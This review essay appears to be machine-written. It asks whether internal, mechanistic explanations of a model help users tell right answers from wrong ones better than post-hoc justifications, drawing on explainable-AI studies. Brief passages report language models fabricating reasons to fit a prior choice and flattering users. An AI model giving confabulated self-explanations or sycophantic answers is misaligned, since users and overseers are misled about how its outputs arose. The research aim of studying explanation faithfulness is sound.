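# Do Explanations of a Model's Internal Path Help Users Judge Its Outputs Better Than Post-Hoc Rationales?

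## Two kinds of explanation, and what it means to judge an output

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. Most current systems are neural networks, large collections of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules by hand, so a doctor, loan officer or chatbot user cannot look them up to see why the system gave an answer. An explanation can give two quite different kinds of reasons.

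*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that sorts photographs into 200 North American bird species, with a sentence to explain each answer. It contrasts two possible explanations, "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" and "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation." A birdwatcher can check the photograph for red eyes, which help distinguish the grebe from a Laysan albatross, another bird with a white neck and black back. The filter means nothing to the birdwatcher, but it is part of the network that produced the answer. The bird's red eyes may be visible in the photograph even if the network didn't use them, since it might have arrived at "grebe" because of the beak or the water in the background.

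The red-eyes sentence is a justification, which Hendricks and colleagues define as detailing how visual evidence "is compatible with a system output". This leaves open whether the model used the evidence at all. The filter sentence is an internal explanation (they called it an introspection explanation), which describes how the model determines its output. They chose to build justifications because these "may be more useful to non-experts", and used a second network to write the sentence from the photograph and the species name.

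*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) applies the same two terms to a system that answers questions about photographs. In one example, the system correctly answers that the person in a picture is skiing. "Because he is on a snowy hill wearing skis" justifies the answer, while an internal explanation would point to the region of the image that the network weighted most when answering. The system mapped both that region and the region it used for the justification, and the two could differ. For the skier, the map for the answer centred on the skis and legs, while the justification also drew on other evidence. The paper compares this to people defending a decision with reasons other than the ones that led them to it.

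Park and colleagues also wrote that internal explanations can lead to a better understanding of the decision process, while justifications "can potentially be clearer to end-users". Alaniz and Akata (2019), in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, similarly considered justifications suited to end users and internal explanations suited to machine-learning practitioners. In a later survey, *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets*, Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha (2021) stated without qualification that humans understand justifications and that systems which show a network's internal behaviour "are not well understood by humans".

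But it began as a guess about internals of the "filter 2" sort. Researchers have since learned to describe much of what happens inside a network in words. That reopens the question of whether an explanation of a network's internal workings can be clear enough to help an ordinary user trust right answers more than wrong ones, and whether it does this better than a good justification.

### Networks, activations and features

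A neural network takes in an image or text as a list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's, and the last layer's numbers determine the output. The numbers at one layer for a given input are called activations, and the units that carry them are called neurons. In an image network, a filter is a small set of weights that slides across the image and responds to one local pattern. "Filter 2 has a high activation" therefore means only that some part of the image strongly matched that filter's pattern.

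Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies networks from within, tries to find out what the pattern is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces its modern form to work from 2014 that found edge detectors in the early layers of an image network and more complex patterns in later layers. In language models, single neurons are often hard to interpret this way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes the model's neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that one neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that represent something a person can name, such as Texas.

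The term "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four current ones: a single neuron, a direction in the space of activations, an entry in a dictionary that an auxiliary network learns, and a component of a circuit. Lindsey and colleagues call their own notion "fuzzy". This vagueness matters most to users when researchers name features. Researchers look at texts that activate a feature and then write a label for it, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the short labels in their diagrams as very rough interpretations. Even an explanation that comes straight from the activations therefore reaches the user in words that a person or program chose.

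Internal explanations also differ in how much they show. A path explanation gives a sequence of internal steps from input to output. An internal reading gives a score or label for the model's state, such as a flattery score, but doesn't show how that state came about or what it led to.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be faithful or plausible, and people easily confuse the two. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Either can occur without the other. A text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will produce convincing prose that may not describe the model, and the filter-2 sentence may be perfectly accurate and convince nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg worry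 most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

Neither plausibility nor faithfulness means that the model's answer is right. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing towards the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. Camburu's definition of faithfulness, which appears in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), is unrelated to whether an explanation offers a sound argument for the task. For example, "because it has red eyes" can be a sound argument for identifying a bird as a grebe even if the network reached that answer some other way.

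A faithful explanation of a bad decision should therefore look bad. Suppose the network calls every bird on open water a grebe. The faithful explanation is then "because of the water", which gives a birdwatcher good reason to doubt the answer. A fluent sentence about red eyes would give no such reason. The case for showing users internal explanations rests largely on examples like this.

Users cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. They add that a claim that a model is interpretable by construction needs testing like any other. They also want to grade faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it doesn't match the model.

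### The trouble with "post-hoc"

Justifications are often called post-hoc rationales, and "post-hoc" has at least three meanings. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, call a method post-hoc if it explains a model after training, even if it works directly on the network's calculations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, use the word for a rationale that a language model writes after its answer, as opposed to a reasoning trace, which it writes before. Alaniz and Akata use it for the output of a second network that justifies the decision of the first.

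The timing of an explanation is a poor guide to which kind it is. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". They then made a diagram in which features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to lead to Austin. They made the diagram after the model had answered, using a simplified stand-in for the model, but it drew on the computation and they could test it on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The red-eyes sentence, as Hendricks and colleagues meant it, contains no claim that such an experiment could refute.

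The two kinds of explanation differ in whether they draw on the computation that produced the answer. A rough test is whether the explanation would change if the network had reached the same answer from the same input through a different computation. An internal explanation should change, but a post-hoc rationale need not.

Some explanations fall between the two kinds. Researchers can make a heat map by altering parts of the input and recording how the output changes. The map depends on the model but shows none of its internal steps. A reasoning trace may well influence the answer that follows, but it is text, not a record of activations, and its faithfulness has to be tested separately. Alaniz and Akata deliberately combined the two kinds. Their classifier reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the image (is it furry, does it have whiskers). The path it shows is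 therefore the one it took, although each yes or no comes from a network whose internal steps nobody can follow.

### What the user is trying to do

Whether an explanation helps depends on what the user needs it for. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) collected 32 papers that had tested explanations on people, and sorted the numerical measures of understanding under three quantities: for an input X, the true answer f(X), the model's answer g(X), and the error z(X), which is 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree.

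Three practical tasks correspond roughly to these. A person reading an answer wants to know whether it is right. They can see g(X) but not f(X), and have to estimate z(X). Someone else may want to predict the model's behavior, which means estimating g for inputs the model has yet to process. A developer who wants to repair a fault has to find inputs where z is 1, trace the cause and change g. Ordinary users face the first task every time they read an answer, and the comparison between justifications and internal explanations matters most there.

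Being able to predict a model's outputs doesn't necessarily mean being able to judge whether they are correct. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who understands no human language and works with a program that sorts texts by topic. If the program highlights "basketball" whenever it files a text under sports, the alien can learn to predict the program. But it still can't tell when "sports" is the wrong topic, because it doesn't know what "basketball" means.

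Baer and colleagues put 200 people in a position similar to the alien's. Participants saw curves with certain stretches highlighted and had to predict whether a simulated AI would label each curve A or B, first in 20 rounds with feedback and then in 20 without. Even when the highlighting was entirely correct, only some participants predicted well above chance. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI had used, some participants with accurate predictions described the wrong one. Participants never had to say whether a label was correct, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people judge an AI's answers.

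Prediction scores can also mislead because an explanation can raise them by giving information about the passage rather than the model. Hong and Roth replaced the human participant with an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which read a model's answer to one question about a passage and predicted the same model's answer to a second. Rationales that the models wrote after answering raised the judge's exact-match score by about 3 to 4.5 points, while reasoning traces raised it by 18 to 24. But traces from Llama-3 also helped the judge predict other models, raising its score by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama-3 itself. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from information about the passage, with a smaller part specific to the model.

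Conversely, an explanation could help users judge outputs without helping with prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. Such a system would already need a signal of its own errors, and showing users that signal directly would work as well. Still, the example shows that better user decisions don't prove an explanation is faithful.

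People repairing a model need something different again from an explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a decision problem in which the developer chooses a modified model and is scored on that model's accuracy on new data. In a related example, a researcher looks inside a language model for the error in the training data that made it flatter its users. An explanation such as "Filter 2 has a high activation" might be enough for these people, since they have the tools to find out what filter 2 responds to. Debugging also assumes, as Chen and colleagues state explicitly, that the developer already knows the right answers.

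Experiments can blur this difference between developer and user. In *Multimodal Explanations*, a later version of the skiing paper, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) had people guess whether the system had answered correctly, on a set where half of its answers were right. On questions about photographs, 57.5% of the guesses were right without an explanation and 70.0% with a written justification and a heat map. On activity recognition, the figure rose from 51.5% to 80.5%. The participants saw the correct answer but not the system's, so they could work out the system's answer from the explanation and compare the two. A user sees the system's answer without being given the correct one, so these results don't show how well explanations help users judge an output. In one of the paper's examples, the system mistook an activity for vacuuming, pointed to an object that resembled a vacuum cleaner,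 and produced a sentence to match. That sentence reveals the mistake to someone who has the correct label, but looks like confirmation to someone who sees only the answer "vacuuming".

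## What an explanation must carry to separate right answers from wrong ones

The vacuuming sentence looks like confirmation because the system would have written much the same sentence if the activity really had been vacuuming. To help a user judge an answer, an explanation has to turn up more often with right answers than with wrong ones, or the other way round. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it is wrong:

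> odds of right after seeing E = odds of right before seeing E × P(E | right) / P(E | wrong)

Here E is the explanation, P(E | right) is how often a right answer comes with such an explanation, and P(E | wrong) is how often a wrong answer does. If the two are equal, the fraction is 1, and the user should trust the answer exactly as much as before, however faithful or pleasing the explanation is.

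The network that calls every bird on open water a grebe has the same faithful explanation, "because of the water", whether the bird is a grebe or not. That explanation gives users reason to trust all of these answers less, but it doesn't help them pick out the wrong ones.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a warning sign in its activations appears in 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Before a user checks for the sign, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. The sign multiplies those odds by 0.10/0.40, which cuts the chance that the answer is right from 70% to about 37%. Its absence multiplies them by 0.90/0.60, which raises the chance to about 78%. Out of 1,000 answers, 190 have the sign, and 120 of those are wrong. A user who always notices the sign, rejects those 190 answers and accepts the rest judges 75% of the answers correctly, compared with 70% for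 someone who accepts everything.

That is a small gain from a fairly good sign, and in this example it disappears once users misread the sign 10% of the time. A user who misreads it a quarter of the time, whether it is there or not, will think they see it in 45% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. If they act on it, they will judge 62.5% of answers correctly and would do better to ignore it. Misreading doesn't make the sign less faithful, but it reduces what the user learns from it, so the E in the formula has to be what the user takes from the display.

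Whether to accept an answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. When the user who misreads explanations thinks an answer is flagged, the odds are still about 1.6 to 1 that it is right. Accepting it is therefore better if both kinds of error are equally bad, but rejecting it is better if accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one.

The user also needs some idea of what the sign means, and experience may not provide it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right answer every time or the wrong one every time. In a last conversation, the chatbot always argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident about. Among participants who had seen the true answer after each earlier conversation,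 67% gave in to the chatbot that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. People who can't find out which answers were wrong will probably have as much trouble learning how reliable an unfamiliar warning sign is.

### Checking the answer and checking the process

A user can check a model's answer against the world or check how the model reached it. A justification can help with checking the answer, but only an internal explanation can help with checking the process. If a model labels a bird a grebe "because it has red eyes," the sentence alone is little evidence that the label is right, since a system that always gives a reason will write a similar one for its mistakes. But a birdwatcher can look at the photograph to see whether the eyes are red, which helps tell a grebe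 from an albatross whatever features the network used.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the AI's claim that there is a way through or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking a proposed one is quick.

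The same kind of explanation can allow verification in one task and not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can verify the answer from that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise, the user still has to read the rest to learn that the reviewer thought the film was terrible. In the maze task, a legal path proves that the exit can be reached, but an illegal path doesn't prove that no legal one exists. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

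Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments, which tested for complementary performance, where the human and the AI together do better than either alone. In 21 cases the explanation didn't allow verification and the team didn't achieve complementary performance. In five it did allow verification and the team succeeded. In the other three the team succeeded without verification, but showing only the AI's answer and its confidence worked too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, already knowing the results. The tasks also differed, since people can check answers to mazes and trivia questions, while many of the failures came from tasks such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can check the answer at the time.

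They accept that an explanation can expose a "fatal flaw" in the process, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights something outside the lung. They argue that this seldom helps, because a model may be wrong for a plausible reason, so that the user notices no problem, or right for a bad reason, so that the user rejects a correct answer. In the worked example, the first case is the 60% of wrong answers without the warning sign, and the second is the 10% of right answers with it. Both cases weaken evidence about the process, but that evidence is worthless only when the flaw appears as often in right answers as in wrong ones.

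A user who spots a flaw still has to solve the problem from scratch, as Fok and Weld also point out, but users can use the flaws they spot to choose which problems to redo. In the worked example, a user who redid the 190 flagged answers out of 1,000 and got them all right would correct 120 of the 300 errors. Verification is better where it is possible, because it can settle whether an answer is right. For a legal question or medical forecast that the user cannot check, evidence about the process may be the only evidence available.

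*Explanations are a Means to an End* objects more directly that an explanation can improve decisions without revealing whether the answer is right. For example, telling a doctor the model's overall accuracy doesn't let her verify any single answer, but if the accuracy is low, she may rely more on what she can see in the patient. This objection seems correct, so "verifiable" is too narrow a description of a useful explanation. But it doesn't justify explanations that leave the user's judgment of right and wrong answers unchanged.

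Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant for a single decision. People often reach an answer by intuition and then give an argument for it, which others can check even though it doesn't describe how the answer was reached. The thousands of weights in a large linear model are a faithful explanation, but they don't help a user check an answer. Faithfulness matters a great deal, however, when the user is checking the model's process. If the model didn't rely on the spot outside the lung, the user has found a flaw in the explanation and not in the diagnosis. Fok and Weld's argument covers only individual decisions, and they expect faithful explanations to be more useful for debugging and auditing models.

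### What the user has to know

Evidence about a process is useful only if someone can recognize a bad process. Chen and colleagues make this point formally. They distinguish the true answers f (the task boundary), the model's answers g (the model boundary), and the model error z. They then ask what an explanation computed from g alone can teach a person who has no relevant knowledge of the task.

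Their first theorem is that an explanation can help a person predict the model's answer when that answer is hidden. The second is that once the answer is visible, the explanation can't help the person find the true answer or detect an error. The input and the model determine the explanation, so it can't add any information about the true answer. Someone who knows nothing about the task does best to follow the model. In their words, "faithfulness to g alone is insufficient", where g is the model.

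Human intuition about the task connects the model boundary to the other two quantities. Chen and colleagues use "intuition" to mean any relevant knowledge, including mistaken beliefs. It may concern relevance (race shouldn't affect a prediction about reoffending) or mechanism (more education shouldn't make a reoffence more likely). An explanation that violates either kind of intuition is a reason to suspect an error, provided that the intuition is sound. For example, a model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as important. The word was informative because the fakes in the model's data came from people hired to invent stays in Chicago hotels, and such people tend to leave out details like the street or neighborhood. A user who didn't know this could reasonably take the explanation as a sign of error and reject good answers.

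Chen and colleagues tested part of this on 242 people, who guessed from someone's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant saw a prediction and which feature had mattered more. Participants agreed with 54% of the predictions when the features had their real names and 71% when they were called "feature A" and "feature B". Some predictions were deliberately odd, and participants needed knowledge of the world to reject them. Among people who believed that education mattered more than age and that both raise income, agreement was 91% when the explanation fitted those beliefs and 84% when it didn't. The predictions were the same in both cases, so the explanation itself had some influence. The profiles were artificial, and the experiment measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether intuition made anyone more accurate.

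An explanation doesn't always help people separate right answers from wrong ones. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that people who thought aloud as they worked drew on intuitions about the outcome, the features and the limits of AI. Explanations that listed important features still made them follow wrong advice more often.

One remedy is to give users the missing knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest attaching error rates to explanations, for instance that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. In terms of the formula, someone measures the fraction in advance and shows it next to the sign.

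### When a model's internals hold more than its answer

The second theorem assumes that the model's answer is the best one it could give. If the activations instead contain information that would have improved the answer, an internal explanation could reveal an error even to a user who knows nothing about the subject.

A model's activations can contain information about the correct answer that its output lacks. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The probes recovered both the answer the model was about to give and the correct one, and further probes could detect when the model was making a mistake. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small language model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did,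 but the model answered YES every time. They tested a probe of the model's activations on forms of argument absent from the probe's training, and it scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of random pairs.

Most of this information was also available without looking inside the model. Before a language model writes a word, it gives every candidate word a score, and the difference between the scores for YES and NO ranked 89% of the pairs correctly. Moving the cut-off between the two words alone raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the scores was 7.6 percentage points in this model and less than one point in a model with 8 billion parameters. A little of the information was available only inside the model, since a probe correctly judged 63% of the 82 conclusions that a 4-billion-parameter model misjudged. But when models wrote their own conclusions,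 ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. All these models are small by current standards, so it is unclear how much of this information is hidden in a leading model.

An internal sign must therefore add to what the user can already see. Both frequencies in the formula should be measured on answers that look alike to the user. If a sign only picks out long answers, and the user already distrusts long answers, the fraction is 1. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Errors are more common in long solutions, in low-confidence solutions and on harder questions. Activations from early in the model's reasoning added little to these clues in comparisons across different questions, but they still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones to the same question, which is more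 useful to a user with one question in front of them.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* includes a proof that an explanation computed from the input and the answer adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how inputs relate to outcomes, because the reasoner could have worked it out from them. The proof also covers explanations based on activations, which are computed from the input as well. Internal explanations, like all others, can therefore help only because people fall short of this ideal, and no real user can redo a network's calculations. Experiments on people are needed to show whether these explanations do help.

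### How experiments measure trust

The most direct measures of calibrated trust are how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The more the first rate exceeds the second, the better calibrated their trust is. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that eight also reported the agreement fraction, the share of all AI advice that people accept. This can't show calibration, because it rises equally whether people accept more right answers or more wrong ones.

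Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, define false trust as the share of the answers a user judged correct that are in fact wrong. It matters to anyone who acts on the answers they accept, but it can also mislead. As Palod and colleagues note, a person can have very little false trust by rejecting nearly everything. The users from the worked example show a milder form of the problem:

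| User | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 30% | 70% |
| Reads the sign perfectly | 90% | 60% | 22% | 75% |
| Misreads it a quarter of the time | 70% | 55% | 25% | 62.5% |

The third user has less false trust than the first and yet makes more mistakes, having thrown away many right answers.

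The results also depend on how often the model is right. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their experiment wrong, because false trust is rare when a model is almost always right. With that mix, the third user would judge 57.5% of answers correctly, compared with 50% for someone who accepts everything, so the sign would seem to help. With a model that is right 70% of the time, the same user relying on the same sign would do worse than someone who accepts everything. An explanation that improves judgments in a balanced experiment may therefore make them worse in ordinary use.

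Explanations can raise people's overall accuracy for reasons that have little to do with their content. *Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyzes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which highlighting the words that mattered to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words, which carries no information about a review, raised it by 7 points. Fok and Weld offer a likely reason: explanations of any quality tend to make people follow the AI, which improves results whenever the AI is better at the task than they are.

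Some experiments ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review did. Researchers can then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who accepts a correct answer already knew it.

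All these measures score people's decisions by whether the AI's answer was right, which can be unfair in a single case. Fok and Weld argue that a person who is right 60% of the time should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Acceptance rates are best used across many answers, to measure whether the explanation helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

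Forward prediction accuracy is the share of cases in which a person who hasn't seen the model's answer correctly predicts either the answer or whether it will be wrong. Predicting the answer tests only knowledge of g. Predicting whether the answer will be wrong is closer to what a user needs, though a user can normally see the answer.

Self-reported trust usually comes from a questionnaire about the system as a whole. One overall rating can't show whether someone trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones, and it may not even show how much they followed the advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI, people who reported more trust agreed with the AI more often overall (a correlation of 0.43). But the correlation was negative within each of the three groups the paper reports separately, clearly so in two of them. Ratings of understanding have a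 similar weakness. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations make people feel they understand a model better but have mixed effects on tests of that understanding.

Ratings contain some information. Jones and colleagues found that they broadly followed participants' behavior and were more sensitive in one respect. Participants who got no feedback rated the always-right and always-wrong chatbots differently for deceptiveness, but gave in to both about equally often.

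## How a justification is built from the input and the answer

The builders of early justification systems also relied heavily on people's ratings to judge their work. These systems learn from sentences that people wrote, so the builders wanted to know whether readers liked the output as much as human writing. Whether the sentences describe the model's decision is a separate question that depends on what information the system has when it writes them.

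### From a photograph to "because it has red eyes"

Hendricks and colleagues' bird explainer has two parts. The first is an existing classifier, a network that names the right species for 84% of photographs. The second writes the explanatory sentence using LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one step at a time and were commonly used to generate text before today's language models.

The sentence writer receives 8,192 activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, which summarize the photograph. It also receives the classifier's predicted species, encoded as numbers that a text network had computed from sentences about that species. At each step, the writer combines both inputs with the words so far, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and picks the next word. It stops when it picks an end-of-sentence marker.

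Hendricks and colleagues trained the writer toward two goals. The first was relevance to the photograph. They used a collection of 11,788 bird photographs, each with five descriptions by people, and adjusted the writer to make the people's words more probable:

> relevance = average over sentences of the sum of log p(next word | earlier words, photograph, species)

A relevant sentence can still be a poor justification. "This is a white bird with grey wings" may be true of the photograph, but it fits several species. The second goal was therefore that a sentence should single out the species. The researchers trained another network to guess the species from a sentence alone, without the photograph. The probability that this guesser gave to the true species became a reward for the writer, and reinforcement learning made high-reward sentences more likely. Training as a whole aimed to increase

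> relevance + λ × expected p(true species | sentence)

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. The guesser was right about only 22% of the human descriptions, though with 200 species that is far above chance. It was right about 59% of the finished system's sentences.

Two experienced birdwatchers ranked the sentences that five versions of the system wrote for each of 91 photographs. The full version had the best average rank, but at 2.78 it was only slightly better than the 3 expected from random ordering. A version that wrote one fixed definition for each species, without using the photograph, came second with 2.92.

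The sentence writer receives neither the weights of the classifier's last step, which turns the 8,192 activations into a score for each species, nor the scores themselves. It therefore has no information about which activations determined the answer or how close "albatross" came to having the highest score. If that step relied on the water behind the bird and still gave "grebe," the writer would be exactly as likely to mention red eyes. Training does not make up for this, since neither goal rewards a true statement about the classifier, and the people who wrote the descriptions were describing birds, not explaining classifications.

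Hendricks and colleagues also gave the explanation model false labels. For a photograph of a cliff swallow with the correct label, the model mentioned a black crown, a brown wing and a white breast. Changing the label to "painted bunting," a brightly colored species, led it to describe a red belly and a blue head, colors that were not in the photograph.

### One map for deciding and another for explaining

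The system in *Attentive Explanations*, which answers questions about photographs, comes closer to its own decision because it shows where it was looking. Park and colleagues divided each photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells. The network combines the features of each cell with the question, computes a score for the cell, and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

> weight of a cell = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all cells

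These weights are the first attention map. The network adds up the cells' features in proportion to their weights and uses the result to choose one of 3,000 possible answers. A cell with almost no weight contributes almost nothing, so the map is a coarse internal explanation that shows which region mattered but not how the network used its features.

In a second pass, the system takes the chosen answer as input along with the photograph and the question, and computes a new set of weights. An LSTM then generates the justification from the newly weighted features, the question and the answer.

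The two maps can differ because they are trained for different purposes. The network computes the first map before it has an answer, and training shapes that map to highlight whatever helps the network choose one. The second map starts from the answer, and training shapes it to highlight whatever helps the network reproduce a sentence written by a person. In the skiing example, the skis and legs may be enough to distinguish skiing from the other possible answers. But people who justify "skiing" also mention the snowy hill, so the network has to give the hill some weight to write about it.

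Park and colleagues measured the difference by asking people to outline the parts of a photograph that best justified the correct answer. On photographs of activities, the explaining map had a rank correlation of 0.37 with these outlines, and the deciding map had one of 0.04. On a second measure, the deciding map was further from the outlines than a map that weighted every cell equally. The two maps were more alike on the question-answering task, where their correlation with each other was 0.46.

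They concluded that the deciding map can help with debugging but may not be the best evidence to show people. In the later version of the system, Park and colleagues present the second map as the visual explanation. This is a drawback for someone trying to judge an answer, because only the deciding map could expose a bad process. Still, the deciding map would be a poor warning sign in this system. If it rarely resembles human evidence even when the answer is right, users can't infer much about a particular answer from a strange-looking map. To address this mismatch, a later driving model is trained to make its two maps agree.

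### Rationales for a game of Frogger

A game-playing program may base each move on numbers that mean nothing to a spectator. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues set out to generate the explanations a person would have given for the same moves in Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. They stated that such an explanation "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process."

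The researchers recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 moves, each paired with a spoken reason. From these pairs they wrote a grammar that could generate similar sentences for any situation, and they used its output to train a translation network. The network's input is the board before the move, the move itself and the board afterward. This input does not show why the program preferred the move to the alternatives.

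Fifty-three people then watched videos of three robots making identical moves. One robot gave these rationales, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values of its options. When participants ranked the robots by satisfaction, the rationalizing robot came first most often and the numerical robot came last most often. The numerical robot's low ranking isn't surprising, because its numbers were a crude internal explanation, about as readable as "filter 2 has a high activation."

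In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar and trained directly on more than 2,000 explanations from 60 players. They built one version that received only the 7-by-7 window of squares around the frog and another that received the whole board. In a first study, 128 people rated the rationales for confidence in the frog, human-likeness, adequate justification and understandability. Both versions scored higher than randomly chosen player explanations and lower than the best player explanations.

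In a second study, 65 people compared the two versions. The whole-board version gave more people confidence (48 to 15). More people also preferred it when the robot had made a mistake (46 to 17) or done something unexpected (45 to 18). Yet the researchers had found that a game-playing program needs only a limited window of the board to learn Frogger well, so the whole-board rationales could cite distant traffic that such a program would never have used.

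Human players made the moves in the videos, so the rationales could not report a program's decisions. Participants still read them as if they did. One thought the detailed version would give "a better sense of the steps taken that lead to the mistake." Another expected to catch mistakes earlier. Neither study tested these expectations, since participants didn't have to judge whether a move was good. Researchers have since run such tests on users with language models' written explanations.

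### Asking a language model why

A user can ask a language model to justify its answer, so no second network is needed. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the resulting explanation does not report how the model produced the answer. To generate the explanation, the model predicts what should follow a text containing the question, the answer and the user's request. This is "simply another execution of the language model." A real report would have to draw on the parameters, activations or training data that produced the answer. If the second run has no access to these, the explanation cannot reflect them, however sensible it sounds.

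In Sarkar's view, asking for the answer and the reason in one message may improve the answer, but the explanation is still only predicted text. He considers even "post-hoc rationalization" too generous a term because it suggests that the model has looked back at what it did, and he proposes "exoplanation" instead.

In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), language models could recover the reason for a choice on a second run if that reason was in their context (the text they were working from), and otherwise supplied one to fit. The models played a game that involved a secret choice among ten possibilities. When no choice appeared in the context, a model's later answers were spread across all ten. Once it had named one, its explanations supported whichever one that was. When the researchers had written both a choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand,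 the model's explanations gave that reason.

Explanations of mistakes can be just as unreliable a guide. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a test in which six models tried to identify a teenager's writing and then, after learning the correct answer, explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 criticized itself most, mentioning stereotypes in 68 of 114 sessions. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six in the sessions that tested its judgment without other influences.

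But Sarkar's premise about access is too strong. When a current language model explains an answer in the same conversation, each new word depends on activations that the network computes for all the earlier text, including the answer. Some trace of the computation that produced the answer may therefore be available, though experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues use the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that, with the right prompting or training, a model can draw on internal information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behavior.

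There is evidence that a model's explanations of its own answers contain information about its behavior that another model's explanations lack. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other AI models predicted a model's behavior better from its own explanations than from those of a different family of models that had given the same answers. This was true for every family tested. Some of the advantage could come from reasoning traces that only the model itself had access to, but it also appeared in Gemma 3, which doesn't write such traces. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models trained to describe their own internal features did so more accurately than other models could. However, Barez and colleagues cite a finding that models are no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are,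 than at predicting other models' temperatures.

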